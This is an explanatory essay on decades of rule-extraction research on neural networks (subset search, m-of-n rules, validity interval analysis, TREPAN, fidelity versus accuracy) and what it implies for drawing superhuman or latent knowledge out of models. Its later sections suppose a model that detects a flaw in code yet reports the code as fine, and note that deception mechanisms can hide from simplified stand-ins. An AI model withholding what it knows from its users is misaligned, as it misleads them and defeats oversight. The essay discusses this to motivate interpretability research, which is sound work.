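# What decades of rule extraction from neural networks imply for eliciting superhuman model knowledge

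## What rule extraction is and what superhuman knowledge means

Rule extraction produces a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton or a formula. Researchers started working on it in the late 1980s, when neural networks had begun to predict well on many problems but nobody could interpret them. The description, called the extracted model, can itself make predictions, so anyone can run it on new inputs and compare its outputs with the network's.

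Some AI systems now outperform every human expert at particular tasks, and scientists want to know what those systems have learned. Safety researchers want to find out what a model represents internally but leaves out of its answers. Both groups want to extract knowledge from neural networks, which rule-extraction researchers spent years trying to do with much smaller ones.

### A network that is also a rule

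A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own (θ):

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + θ

In the simplest kind of unit, the activation is 1 if this sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. More often, the activation is a smooth S-shaped function of the sum, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which lies between 0 and 1. Input units hold the features of a case, hidden units combine them, and output units give the answer. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the right answer on example cases and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

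Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives a network small enough to check by hand. Five inputs, each true (1) or false (0), feed a single output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and θ is −9. Three rules describe this network completely. It answers yes if:

- x₁ and x₂ and x₃ are true; or
- x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false; or
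- x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false.

In the second rule, x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, so the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero. The inputs x₃ and x₄ can't lower the sum because neither has a negative weight. Without the condition on x₅ the rule would fail, since a true x₅ can bring the sum down to −3.

An equivalent but shorter description is that x₁ must be true, together with at least two of the three conditions "x₂", "x₃" and "not x₅". The second part is an m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. A third way to describe the network is a decision tree, in which each answer determines either the next question or the final result. If each question can concern only one input, the tree for this network needs six questions. If m-of-n questions are allowed, it needs two. The network is the same in every case, so how readable it looks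 depends partly on the language chosen to describe it.

As Craven points out, a finite set of rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete answers, because the number of possible inputs is finite. But there may be far too many rules to read. Craven gives several reasons why real networks are hard to inspect. They had hundreds or thousands of weights even in 1996 (today's largest have many billions). The effect of one input often depends on the values of others. And a property that is meaningful to people may exist only as a pattern across many hidden units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

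### From expert systems to a taxonomy

The first extracted rules were a by-product of work on expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules usually obtained by questioning a specialist. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, considered collecting and debugging those rules the most difficult and expensive part of building an expert system, and replaced them with a small network trained on examples. The system, MACIE, stored everything it learned in a table of integer weights.

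Gallant's demonstration used a fictional lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses, including that nothing was wrong. After about a minute of training, the network scored roughly 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy cases, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. It diagnosed a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided the other readings fitted the pattern. Gallant expected a hand-written rule to look at the hydrogen gauges and miss the fault, so even in this toy problem the weights held information that the obvious rule did not.

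MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although its knowledge base contained none. The program worked them out from the network's weights. A reader who sees only the rule cannot tell whether it reflects what the weights did or merely fits the conclusion. An explanation that is plausible but not derived from what produced the behaviour is confabulated, and every later method risks producing one.

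Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the connectionist (neural-network) expert systems that Gallant published in 1988. Within a few years there were enough methods to need classifying. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation, and proposed the taxonomy that most later surveys adopted. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, list its five dimensions as the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internals, whether it requires a special architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it takes to extract them.

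Rule extraction methods came to be classified by how much of the network's internals they use. A decompositional method reads the weights and activations of individual units, writes rules for each unit, and combines them into rules for the whole network. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs on queried inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two. For Craven's five-input network, a decompositional method would work from the five weights and θ, while a pedagogical one could run all 32 possible inputs and find rules that reproduce the outputs. Both would produce equivalent rules. With a few hundred inputs, there are too many combinations to try, so a pedagogical method has to guess the rules from a sample.

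In *The truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) described rule extraction as "eliciting the knowledge embedded in" trained networks, which is close to the wording people use now. They also added a category, "compositional", for methods that recover finite-state automata from recurrent networks, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads a sequence.

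For the quality of the rules, Andrews and colleagues named four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the extracted model gives the same answer as the network. Suppose someone kept only the first of Craven's three rules. The network answers yes on 8 of the 32 possible inputs, and that rule covers only 4 of them, so the two agree on 28 inputs and fidelity is 87.5 percent. A trivial description that always answers no would score 75 percent, and a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

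Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Measuring it requires knowing the true answers, because the network may be wrong. For the same reason, an extracted model can gain accuracy while losing fidelity, which is its agreement with the network, or the reverse.

An extraction method is consistent if retraining the network and extracting again produces rules that classify the test cases the same way. Comprehensibility is how well a person can follow, apply or learn from the description. In practice, researchers counted the rules and the conditions in each as a proxy. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, conceded that comprehensibility was "problematic to measure" and counted the nodes and symbols in their trees instead.

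None of the four criteria tests whether the description reaches its answers in the way the network does. Three of them compare answers, and the fourth, as people applied it, measures length. An extracted model could therefore do well on all four while using a different mechanism from the network's.

### Discovery as a motive, and a disappointing first decade

Most of the early work aimed to give people such as doctors and engineers grounds for trusting a network's decisions. Craven and Shavlik also named scientific discovery as a motive. They wrote that a learning system may find features and relationships in data whose importance nobody had recognised, and that a readable description would let people review them. They added that extraction is worth the trouble only where neural networks predict better than methods whose output is readable from the start. This condition still matters, because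 elsewhere one can use the readable method.

In *Rule Extraction*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote that after nearly a decade of active research, the technology had not had as significant an impact as it should have. They thought the methods could still matter a great deal if researchers attended to several issues that the field commonly overlooked. Because they were insiders arguing for more work, their admission of limited impact is more credible than their optimism.

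The publication record since then suggests that the field stalled. El Mekkaoui and colleagues collected 89 papers on extracting rules from feedforward networks, in which activations pass only from inputs to outputs. The first dates from 1988. Many followed during the 1990s, then publication slowed, perhaps because interest in neural networks had declined. It has picked up again in recent years. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few hidden layers.

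### Knowledge nobody has, and knowledge a model does not report

The present interest in getting knowledge out of models covers two aims that are easy to run together.

Superhuman knowledge is something true about the world that a model has captured and no person knows. It is narrower than superhuman performance. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division but contains no mathematics that people don't already know. A model has superhuman knowledge when its success on new cases depends on a regularity missing from human theory, and extraction succeeds when people can state that regularity and use it. A model has already produced such knowledge. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof ("OpenAI shifts the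 boundary of automated reasoning", The Decoder, May 2026). Mathematicians could read that result because it was a proof, but a network that predicts which compounds will kill a bacterium may offer only good predictions and a very large table of weights.

The other is latent knowledge, which is information that a model represents internally, and may use, but does not state when asked. This information may be ordinary. For example, a model reviewing a program might represent that the code contains a flaw but still report that the code is fine. Any competent programmer could confirm the flaw by reading the code, but people lack access to the model's internal state.

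The two aims call for different evidence. A claim to have extracted superhuman knowledge has to be confirmed by experiment, proof, or prediction on new cases. Whether the network actually used the extracted law matters less, since a true law is useful wherever it came from. A claim about latent knowledge has to be right about the model, and fidelity in the 1990s sense can be badly misleading evidence for that. If a model has detected a flaw in some code but keeps answering that the code is fine, a pedagogical method that learns from those answers will reproduce the omission and score 100 percent on fidelity. Finding the omission requires examining the model's internals or finding other behaviour that reveals the information.

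Both can also happen at once, when a model represents something that no person knows and does not report it. In that case no programmer can confirm the flaw, and a convincing fabrication would be hardest to catch.

### Present-day tools for looking inside

Researchers now rarely try to turn a whole large model into rules. They look for particular properties in its activations, mostly with three tools.

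A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether the sentence the network is processing is true. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. In Craven's example, a probe could read x₄ off the input units perfectly, but x₄ has a weight of zero, so it never affects the network's answer.

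Using a probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for, but using a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then look at the cases where a feature is active and propose a name for it.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal quantity, made to see whether behaviour changes as an explanation implies it should. The three rules for Craven's network imply that switching x₅ from false to true will turn a yes into a no only when x₁ is true and exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is, which anyone can check. An experimenter cannot use interventions to test an explanation that makes no such prediction.

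These tools work on networks that researchers in the 1990s could not have handled, and they have far more computing power behind them. How much that helps depends on what caused the earlier difficulties. Some may have come from small networks and crude tools, and those should already be fading. Others may be inherent in the task, because what a network has learned may have no description that is at once short, faithful and true, and better tools would not change that. The history of rule extraction can help determine which difficulties were of which kind.

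## How rules were taken from trained networks

To judge whether rule extraction stalled because of its tools or because of the task, we need to know what the methods did and what they assumed. Decompositional methods relied on units being either fully on or fully off. Pedagogical methods assumed nothing about the units, but they needed realistic inputs to query the network with.

### Finding the inputs that switch a unit on

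The early decompositional methods took one unit at a time and looked for sets of inputs that guarantee it switches on. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each true (1) or false (0), every weight is 2, and the bias θ is −9. Five true inputs switch the unit on, since 10 − 9 = 1, but four leave it off, since 8 − 9 = −1. A subset search tries the ten single inputs, the 45 pairs, the 120 sets of three and the 210 sets of four without success, then finds that all 252 sets of five are enough. It discards larger sets because each contains a set of five that is already enough.

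The single m-of-n rule "at least five of these ten" describes the same behaviour as 252 rules with five conditions each, or 1,260 conditions in all. Writing out an m-of-n rule in full takes one rule for every way of choosing m conditions from n (Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh, 2023, *Generalizing conjunctive and disjunctive rule learning to learning m-of-n concepts*). The paper also gives a more compact nested form, based on the fact that the rule holds if m of the first n − 1 conditions hold, or if m − 1 of them hold and the last one does too. For five of ten, even this form needs 461 conditions.

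Inputs with negative weights can switch a unit off again, so the search has to account for them. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a version of subset search that first finds sets of positively weighted inputs that are enough to activate the unit. For each set, it then finds the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel it. In Craven's five-input network (weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, θ −9), a true x₅ cancels x₁ and x₂, so that rule needs "not x₅". With x₃ true as well, the sum is 5, and x₅ can't bring it below zero, so "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" needs no exception.

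The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical versions restrict the search. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first such methods in 1988, limited the number of conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead, and still got about 300 rules for each of two problems in recognising DNA sequences. They noticed that many of those rules were fragments of m-of-n rules.

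For a network with hidden units, a decompositional method repeats the search for every hidden and output unit, then combines the results. Craven gives an example in which the output unit is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit requires x₁ and x₂, the second requires x₂, x₃ and x₄, and the third requires only x₅. Substituting these conditions into the output unit's rule describes the output in terms of the inputs alone.

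### Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n algorithm

Instead of finding hundreds of fragments and leaving a reader to spot the pattern, Towell and Shavlik looked for m-of-n rules directly. They illustrate their algorithm with a unit that has seven inputs, three with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. Suppose that θ is −11, so the weighted inputs must add up to more than 11 to switch the unit on. The algorithm has six steps:

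1. Group similar weights. Each weight starts as a group of its own, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. The seven weights end up in two groups.
2. Average them. Every weight takes the mean of its group, here 6.1 or 1.1. Inputs in the same group are now interchangeable, so only the number of true ones matters.
3. Drop idle groups. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is too little. Two large weights make 12.2, which is enough without help. The small weights can never change the outcome, so the algorithm removes them. It also removes any group that makes no difference to the unit on any training case.
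4. Refit the biases. "Bias" is the usual name for θ. The earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on, so the algorithm freezes the weights and retrains only the biases. It also makes the S-shaped activation function steeper, which brings the units closer to switches. In this example the biases can stay as they are.
5. Form one rule per unit. Here the unit is on if 6.1 times the number of true inputs, out of the three that remain, is more than 11.
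6. Simplify. The numbers can go, because the rule amounts to "at least two of these three".

Simplifying is harder when several groups remain. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules can replace this sum. The unit is on if at least two of B to E are true, if at least one of B to E and at least two of X to Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. When the replacement would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the sum.

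The extracted rules often remained weighted sums. One of the DNA problems was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. The algorithm extracted eight rules for the two regions where a protein binds to the promoter, and five of them were still weighted sums. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, objected that such rules may be hard for people to interpret and reason about.

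Alexander and Mozer's method represents each possible m-of-n rule as an ideal pattern of weights, called a template, and finds the template closest to a unit's actual weights. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, the template has weight p for each input the rule lists, −p for each it lists in negated form, zero for all other inputs, and a bias of (1 + n − 2m)p, with p chosen to give the closest fit. The sum is then p when exactly m conditions are true, which turns the unit on, and −p when one fewer is true, which turns it off. A unit with ten inputs could compute 393,660 different m-of-n rules, but Alexander and Mozer showed that only 30 templates need checking. For promoters, they obtained a single rule that requires any five of 13 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, at particular positions. They expected their rules to be less accurate than Towell and Shavlik's, and accepted this because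 the rules were simpler.

Their method also gives an extraction error, which is the squared distance between the template and the actual weights, divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Unlike fidelity, which compares only answers, this error compares the rule with the weights that produce them. A low error is therefore some evidence that the rule came from the unit and wasn't just fitted to its output, though only for that unit.

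### What decompositional methods assumed

The m-of-n algorithm suited the unusual networks that Towell and Shavlik built. A program called KBANN turned biologists' existing rules into a network, with strong connections for the conditions in each rule and weak ones elsewhere. Training then corrected the rules by adjusting the weights. According to Craven, the weights started out near 4, −4 or 0, so the groups of similar weights that the algorithm looks for existed before training and mostly survived it. Each hidden unit also started out representing a conclusion in the original rules. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training left these meanings intact, and reported that this was usually true of the networks they examined.

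An ordinary network starts with random weights and hidden units that have no assigned meaning. Towell found that the algorithm didn't extract small, accurate sets of rules from such networks. Craven responded by adding a training penalty that pulls each unit's weights towards a few shared values. Other researchers used penalties that pushed weights towards −6, 0 or 6, or pruned connections during training. But a network trained in these ways may learn something different from what an ordinary one would. Craven conceded that changing the training sidesteps the problem when an ordinary network suits the task best. The rules then describe a different network, and what the better one learned has not been extracted.

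All these methods also assumed that hidden units act as switches. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −3 and receives a weight of 4 from each of two hidden units. If the hidden units can only be on or off, the rule is that the output is on when either hidden unit is on. But if both have an activation of 0.4, the rule treats them as off and predicts that the output is off. The actual sum is 1.6 + 1.6 − 3 = 0.2, so the output is on. Craven notes that trained networks often use such in-between values, and that they often use many hidden units to represent a smaller number of features. Describing each unit separately then produces many rules about units that mean little by themselves.

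The closest present-day counterpart is circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how features inside a model combine to produce others. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to try to deal with the same difficulty, by looking for features spread over many units.

### Proving a rule with intervals

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) rejected the unit-by-unit approach for this reason. Its method, validity interval analysis, uses every weight in the network but produces rules only about inputs and outputs. It can prove that a rule always holds for the network.

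The method tests the rule that Craven's five-input network answers yes whenever x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false by assuming that the network answers no on some such input and looking for a contradiction. It gives every unit an interval in which its activation must lie. Here x₁ and x₂ must equal 1 and x₅ must equal 0, while x₃ and x₄ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The sum is then at least 1, but a "no" requires a sum of zero or less. The network therefore cannot answer no on any of these inputs, which proves the rule.

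If the rule omits x₅, the sum can lie anywhere from −3 to 5, so there is no contradiction. Working backwards from the "no" still narrows the possible inputs. A "no" requires the sum, 1 + 4x₃ − 4x₅, to be zero or less, so x₅ must be at least 0.25 and x₃ at most 0.75. Since these inputs are always 0 or 1, x₅ has to be true and x₃ false. The network does answer no in that case, which refutes the rule.

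In a network with hidden layers, the method makes these forward and backward passes one layer of weights at a time. The forward pass finds the lowest and highest sum that each unit can receive, given the intervals in the layer before it. The backward pass finds the lowest and highest activation that each earlier unit can have, given the intervals in the layer after it. The method converts each activation interval into the range of sums that would produce it, which removes the S-shaped function and leaves only linear constraints. Linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a sum under such constraints, then gives the bounds. The intervals never widen. If they leave no possible activation for some unit, the rule holds.

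Gallant had earlier used only forward passes. A small example shows what the backward pass adds. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units with opposite weights and biases, so their activations, h₁ and h₂, always add to 1. The output unit's sum is 4h₁ + 4h₂ − 3, which is always 1, so the rule that the network always outputs yes is true. If each hidden unit can range from about 0.02 to 0.98, a forward pass can't prove this rule, because it can't rule out that both are at 0.02. But a no would require h₁ + h₂ to be at most 0.75, so neither could exceed 0.73. Passing that limit back to the input and then forward again shows that neither can be below 0.27, and therefore that neither can exceed 0.48. But if one is at most 0.48, the other must be at least 0.52, and this contradiction proves the rule.

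The method can still fail to confirm a true rule. Thrun explains that linear programming treats the layers separately, so the intervals may stay wider than they should be. Refuting a rule therefore takes a counterexample.

Validity interval analysis needs a source of rules to test, so Thrun generated them by starting from single inputs that the network had classified and gradually widening the range allowed for each feature, checking after every step that the rule still held. He tried this on a network that had learned the geometry of a robot arm with five joints, to find which joint angles would keep the arm from hitting its table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3. That rule covered 17.1 percent of all possible configurations. The rules became much narrower close to the boundary between safe and unsafe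 configurations. On average, the first ten rules covered 30.2 percent of the space, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4 percent. Every rule was provably true of the network, but 10,000 rules are too many for a person to take in. Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact.

### TREPAN

Pedagogical methods extract rules from a network's inputs and outputs, without looking at its weights. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treats extraction as a learning problem in which the trained network labels the examples. A learning program usually has a fixed set of examples, but here the network can label as many new ones as needed. Craven and Shavlik's later algorithm, TREPAN, uses these additional labels to build a decision tree.

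TREPAN treats the network as an oracle, meaning that it accepts the network's answers as correct. It first replaces the true answers in the training data with the network's, because the aim is to describe the network, including its mistakes. It then grows a tree from the top. At each point, or node, it chooses a question that separates the inputs according to the network's answers.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets covered 303 heart patients, so after four questions that each split the group evenly, only about 19 patients would be left at a node. TREPAN generates artificial cases to make up the shortfall, so that it has at least 1,000 cases to consider before choosing each question, or 10,000 in the experiments in Craven's thesis.

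TREPAN generates a case by drawing each feature's value from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. The case must also fit the answers that lead to the node, so if the path includes "over 60", every patient generated there is over 60. The network then classifies the case.

TREPAN grows the tree best-first, meaning that it always expands the node where the tree has most to gain. It scores each node as follows:

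score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node. Fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that 40 percent of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. A node that 10 percent reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

The questions can be m-of-n conditions. TREPAN finds the best question about a single feature and then tries adding conditions to it, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, it can move from "two of a and b" to "two of a, b and c" or "three of a, b and c". It uses each feature in at most one such question along a path. Otherwise, finding a case that satisfies all the questions above a node could be computationally hard.

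A node becomes a leaf, which gives a final answer, when the network puts nearly all the cases there in one class. Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN keep querying the network until there was less than a 5 percent chance that the main class made up under 95 percent of cases. Fifty-two unanimous answers are enough, according to the formula in Craven's thesis. The whole tree stops growing when it reaches the size the user chose. This limit was 15 questions in Craven and Shavlik's experiments and 31 in the thesis. The 15-question trees agreed with their networks on most test cases.

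The cap on questions keeps the tree short however complex the network is. If a network's behaviour would take 500 questions to describe, TREPAN still returns 15, and only the fidelity score shows that something is missing. Craven designed the algorithm on the assumption that a description both concise and perfectly faithful often doesn't exist. It grows the tree best-first to get the most fidelity from a limited number of questions.

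Since TREPAN needs only a model's answers, it also works on other kinds of model. Craven applied it to ensembles of 20 networks and to a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building.

### Queries about inputs that never occur

Drawing each feature separately ignores the relationships between features. Suppose that half the patients in a hospital's records are men and a tenth of all patients are pregnant. If a program draws sex and pregnancy independently, one in 20 of the patients it invents will be a pregnant man. The network will classify such a patient, as it will any list of numbers, but its training data contained no such patients. The problem gets worse quickly as features are added. If 20 yes-or-no features form ten pairs, and the two features in each pair always match and both values are equally common, fewer than one in 1,000 independently drawn cases will be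 possible.

A tree that reproduces the network's answers about impossible patients, such as pregnant men, describes the network accurately. But if the tree is limited to 15 questions, each one used on impossible patients leaves one fewer for real patients.

The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis has a partial remedy. When the training cases that reach a node differ significantly from those higher up, TREPAN re-estimates the distributions from those cases alone. For example, the real patients who answer yes to "pregnant?" are all women, so the patients it generates below that answer will be women too. This only helps with features that depend on something the tree has already tested.

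Craven tested invented cases by switching them off on six problems. Without them, the trees were clearly less faithful on heart disease, promoters and the stress patterns of English words. Removing them made little difference on two other problems, and it made the trees considerably more faithful on a dataset of telephone faults. Craven attributes this last result to the many known dependencies in the telephone features, which made the invented cases misleading. Another test supports this explanation, because drawing values uniformly, without regard to how common they are, made the telephone trees much worse still. Re-estimating the distributions at each node made almost no difference on any of the six problems.

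Craven also suggested querying the network on real, unlabelled inputs, since the network supplies the labels. Biologists, for instance, had plenty of DNA sequences that they had not yet characterised. Two present-day counterparts are distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, and asking a model questions. Both can draw on huge stores of real text, but researchers still have to invent inputs for situations that are rare or have not yet arisen.

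## Fidelity to the network and accuracy about the world

A perfectly faithful TREPAN tree would repeat every mistake its network makes. Someone trying to understand the network would want those mistakes included, but a doctor using the tree to diagnose patients would not. For years, researchers nevertheless scored extracted rules on both fidelity and accuracy, and tried to maximize both.

### Zhou's dilemma

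Zhou argued in 2004 that this is sometimes impossible. Let h(x) be the true answer for an input x, N(x) the network's answer, and R(x) the answer that the extracted rules give. Over a set of test inputs, the two measures are:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

The argument has four steps:

1. Trained networks make mistakes, so for some input t, N(t) differs from h(t).
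2. The rules give one answer for t, so they can match the network or the truth but not both. Matching the network costs accuracy, and matching the truth costs fidelity.
3. Rules with 100 percent fidelity therefore have exactly the network's accuracy. If some rules are more accurate than their network, making them fully faithful makes them less accurate.
4. Since nobody can always maximise both scores, researchers have to choose between them, and the right choice depends on what they want the rules for.

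Extracted rules sometimes outperform their network, and Zhou cites six studies that observed this. In one of them, by Zhou and colleagues, one setting of an algorithm gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. The usual criteria could not determine which setting was better.

Zhou answered that researchers had confused two tasks. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is an accurate predictor that people can read. The network is only a tool for getting one, so fidelity is irrelevant. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand how the network works, so fidelity matters and accuracy doesn't. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable here, because they can't describe it exactly.

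Fidelity and accuracy can conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong, so the gap between the two scores can never exceed the network's error rate. An extracted model that falls well short on both can improve on both at once. Distillation research fits this pattern. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that higher fidelity came with higher accuracy when the student model was much less accurate than its teacher. But when a student learned from a teacher of the same kind, failing to match the teacher could make the student more accurate. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

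Getting new scientific knowledge out of a model is extraction *using* networks, so the extracted rules should be judged by their accuracy about the world. Fidelity, however, is much easier to measure. A network that predicts which compounds kill bacteria will classify any compound immediately, but finding out whether the compound actually kills them may take a laboratory experiment. If the network is wrong about a whole family of compounds, a perfectly faithful rule will reproduce the error, which will then look like a discovery.

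Finding latent knowledge is extraction *for* networks, except that N(x) has to stand for what the model represents internally, which its stated answer may leave out. Suppose researchers train a probe on programs that experts have labelled as flawed or sound, and the model mistakenly represents one flawed program as sound. If the probe answers "flawed" for that program, it describes the program correctly but misreports how the model represents it. Researchers who checked the probe only against the experts' labels would count this answer as a success.

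Zhou also treated fidelity as the key test of whether rules explain how a network works, but rules can give the same answers as the network through a different mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers build a simpler stand-in for a model and find no mechanism for deception in it, the original may still have one.

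### TREPAN's scores on four problems

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems with two possible answers each. These were diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences), finding the regions of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 sequences), and telling which party members of the US Congress belonged to from their votes (435 members). For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns a decision tree directly from the data. All the scores, in percent, are for cases held back from training:

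| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The networks were the most accurate on every problem, and TREPAN's trees came second. TREPAN's lead over C4.5 was statistically significant except on promoters. Oddly, the promoter tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network it was meant to imitate.

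Craven and Shavlik did not report the figures in the next table, but they follow from the first table by arithmetic:

| Problem | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats | Agreement expected if errors were independent | Recovered advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 90% | 71.9% | 80% |
| Promoters | 40% | 80.5% | 52% |
| Protein coding | 58% | 86.5% | 29% |
| Voting | 83% | 84.4% | 53% |

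The share of repeated errors comes from the fact that, with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same. The tree and the network therefore disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = network error + tree error − 2 × joint error

Joint error is the share of cases that both the network and the tree get wrong. For heart disease, 5.9 = 15.5 + 18.2 − 2 × joint error, so the joint error is 13.9 percent of patients. The network was wrong about 15.5 percent, so the tree repeated about 90 percent of the network's mistakes. For promoters, the joint error is 3.75 percent and the network's error is 9.4 percent, so the tree repeated about 40 percent.

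The heart-disease tree therefore describes its network well, including the network's mistakes. The promoter tree detects promoters reasonably well but is a poor guide to where its network fails. It gave the right answer for about 60 percent of the sequences that the network got wrong, and misclassified many that the network got right.

### Agreement that comes from both being right

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither learned from the other. If the promoter tree and its network made their errors independently, both would be right on 0.906 × 0.876 = 79.4 percent of sequences and both wrong on 0.094 × 0.124 = 1.2 percent, so they would agree on about 80.5 percent. The tree's fidelity of 85.7 percent is only five points higher, which makes it weaker evidence that the tree imitates the network than it looks. For heart disease, fidelity is 22 points above the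 baseline calculated the same way.

Even this baseline is probably too low. Some cases are hard for any method, perhaps because they are ambiguous or recorded wrongly, so models trained separately on the same data tend to share some errors. A better baseline would be how often the network agrees with the C4.5 tree, which was trained without the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik's published averages don't include that figure.

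The same problem affects attempts to learn about closed language models by studying open ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, how strongly one model leaned towards "yes" accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the other. This fell to 42 and 35 percent when questions with each true answer were analysed separately, so much of the agreement came from both models getting the questions right. The paper also tested which sentences affected the answers by removing one at a time. The models agreed less about this than about the answers, so a good match in answers was a poor guide to whether two models relied on the same evidence.

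### The part only the network knew

Recovered advantage is the part of the network's lead over a simple model that the extracted model keeps:

recovered advantage = (extracted accuracy − simple accuracy) / (network accuracy − simple accuracy)

With C4.5 as the simple model, the protein-coding figure is (91.4 − 90.3) / (94.1 − 90.3) = 1.1 / 3.8, or about 29 percent.

The protein-coding tree agreed with its network on 92.4 percent of sequences but lost about 71 percent of the network's accuracy advantage over readable methods such as C4.5. Most of the agreement was on sequences that C4.5 could have classified too. The 71 percent loss is the most important of these figures for superhuman knowledge, because the accuracy advantage would be the evidence for anything the network had learned that readable methods miss.

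Fidelity alone often can't show whether an extracted tree kept any of its network's lead over C4.5. The tree can be less accurate than the network by as much as the rate at which the two disagree. On protein coding, they disagreed on 7.6 percent of sequences and the network's lead was 3.8 points, so a tree with the same fidelity could have been less accurate than C4.5. Heart disease was the only problem where the disagreement (5.9 percent) was smaller than the lead (13.5 points), so fidelity alone was enough to show that the tree kept at least 56 percent of the lead.

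The result also depends on which simple model sets the baseline. Craven and Shavlik also tested ID2-of-3, which learns trees from the data but can use m-of-n questions, as TREPAN does. It is arguably the fairer baseline, because it isolates what TREPAN gained from the network rather than from using a richer kind of question. Against ID2-of-3, recovered advantage falls to 16 percent on protein coding but rises to 68 percent on voting. The voting figure is unreliable because the network classified only about 13 more members of Congress correctly than C4.5 did. Protein coding has by far the most data and the lowest recovered advantage against either baseline.

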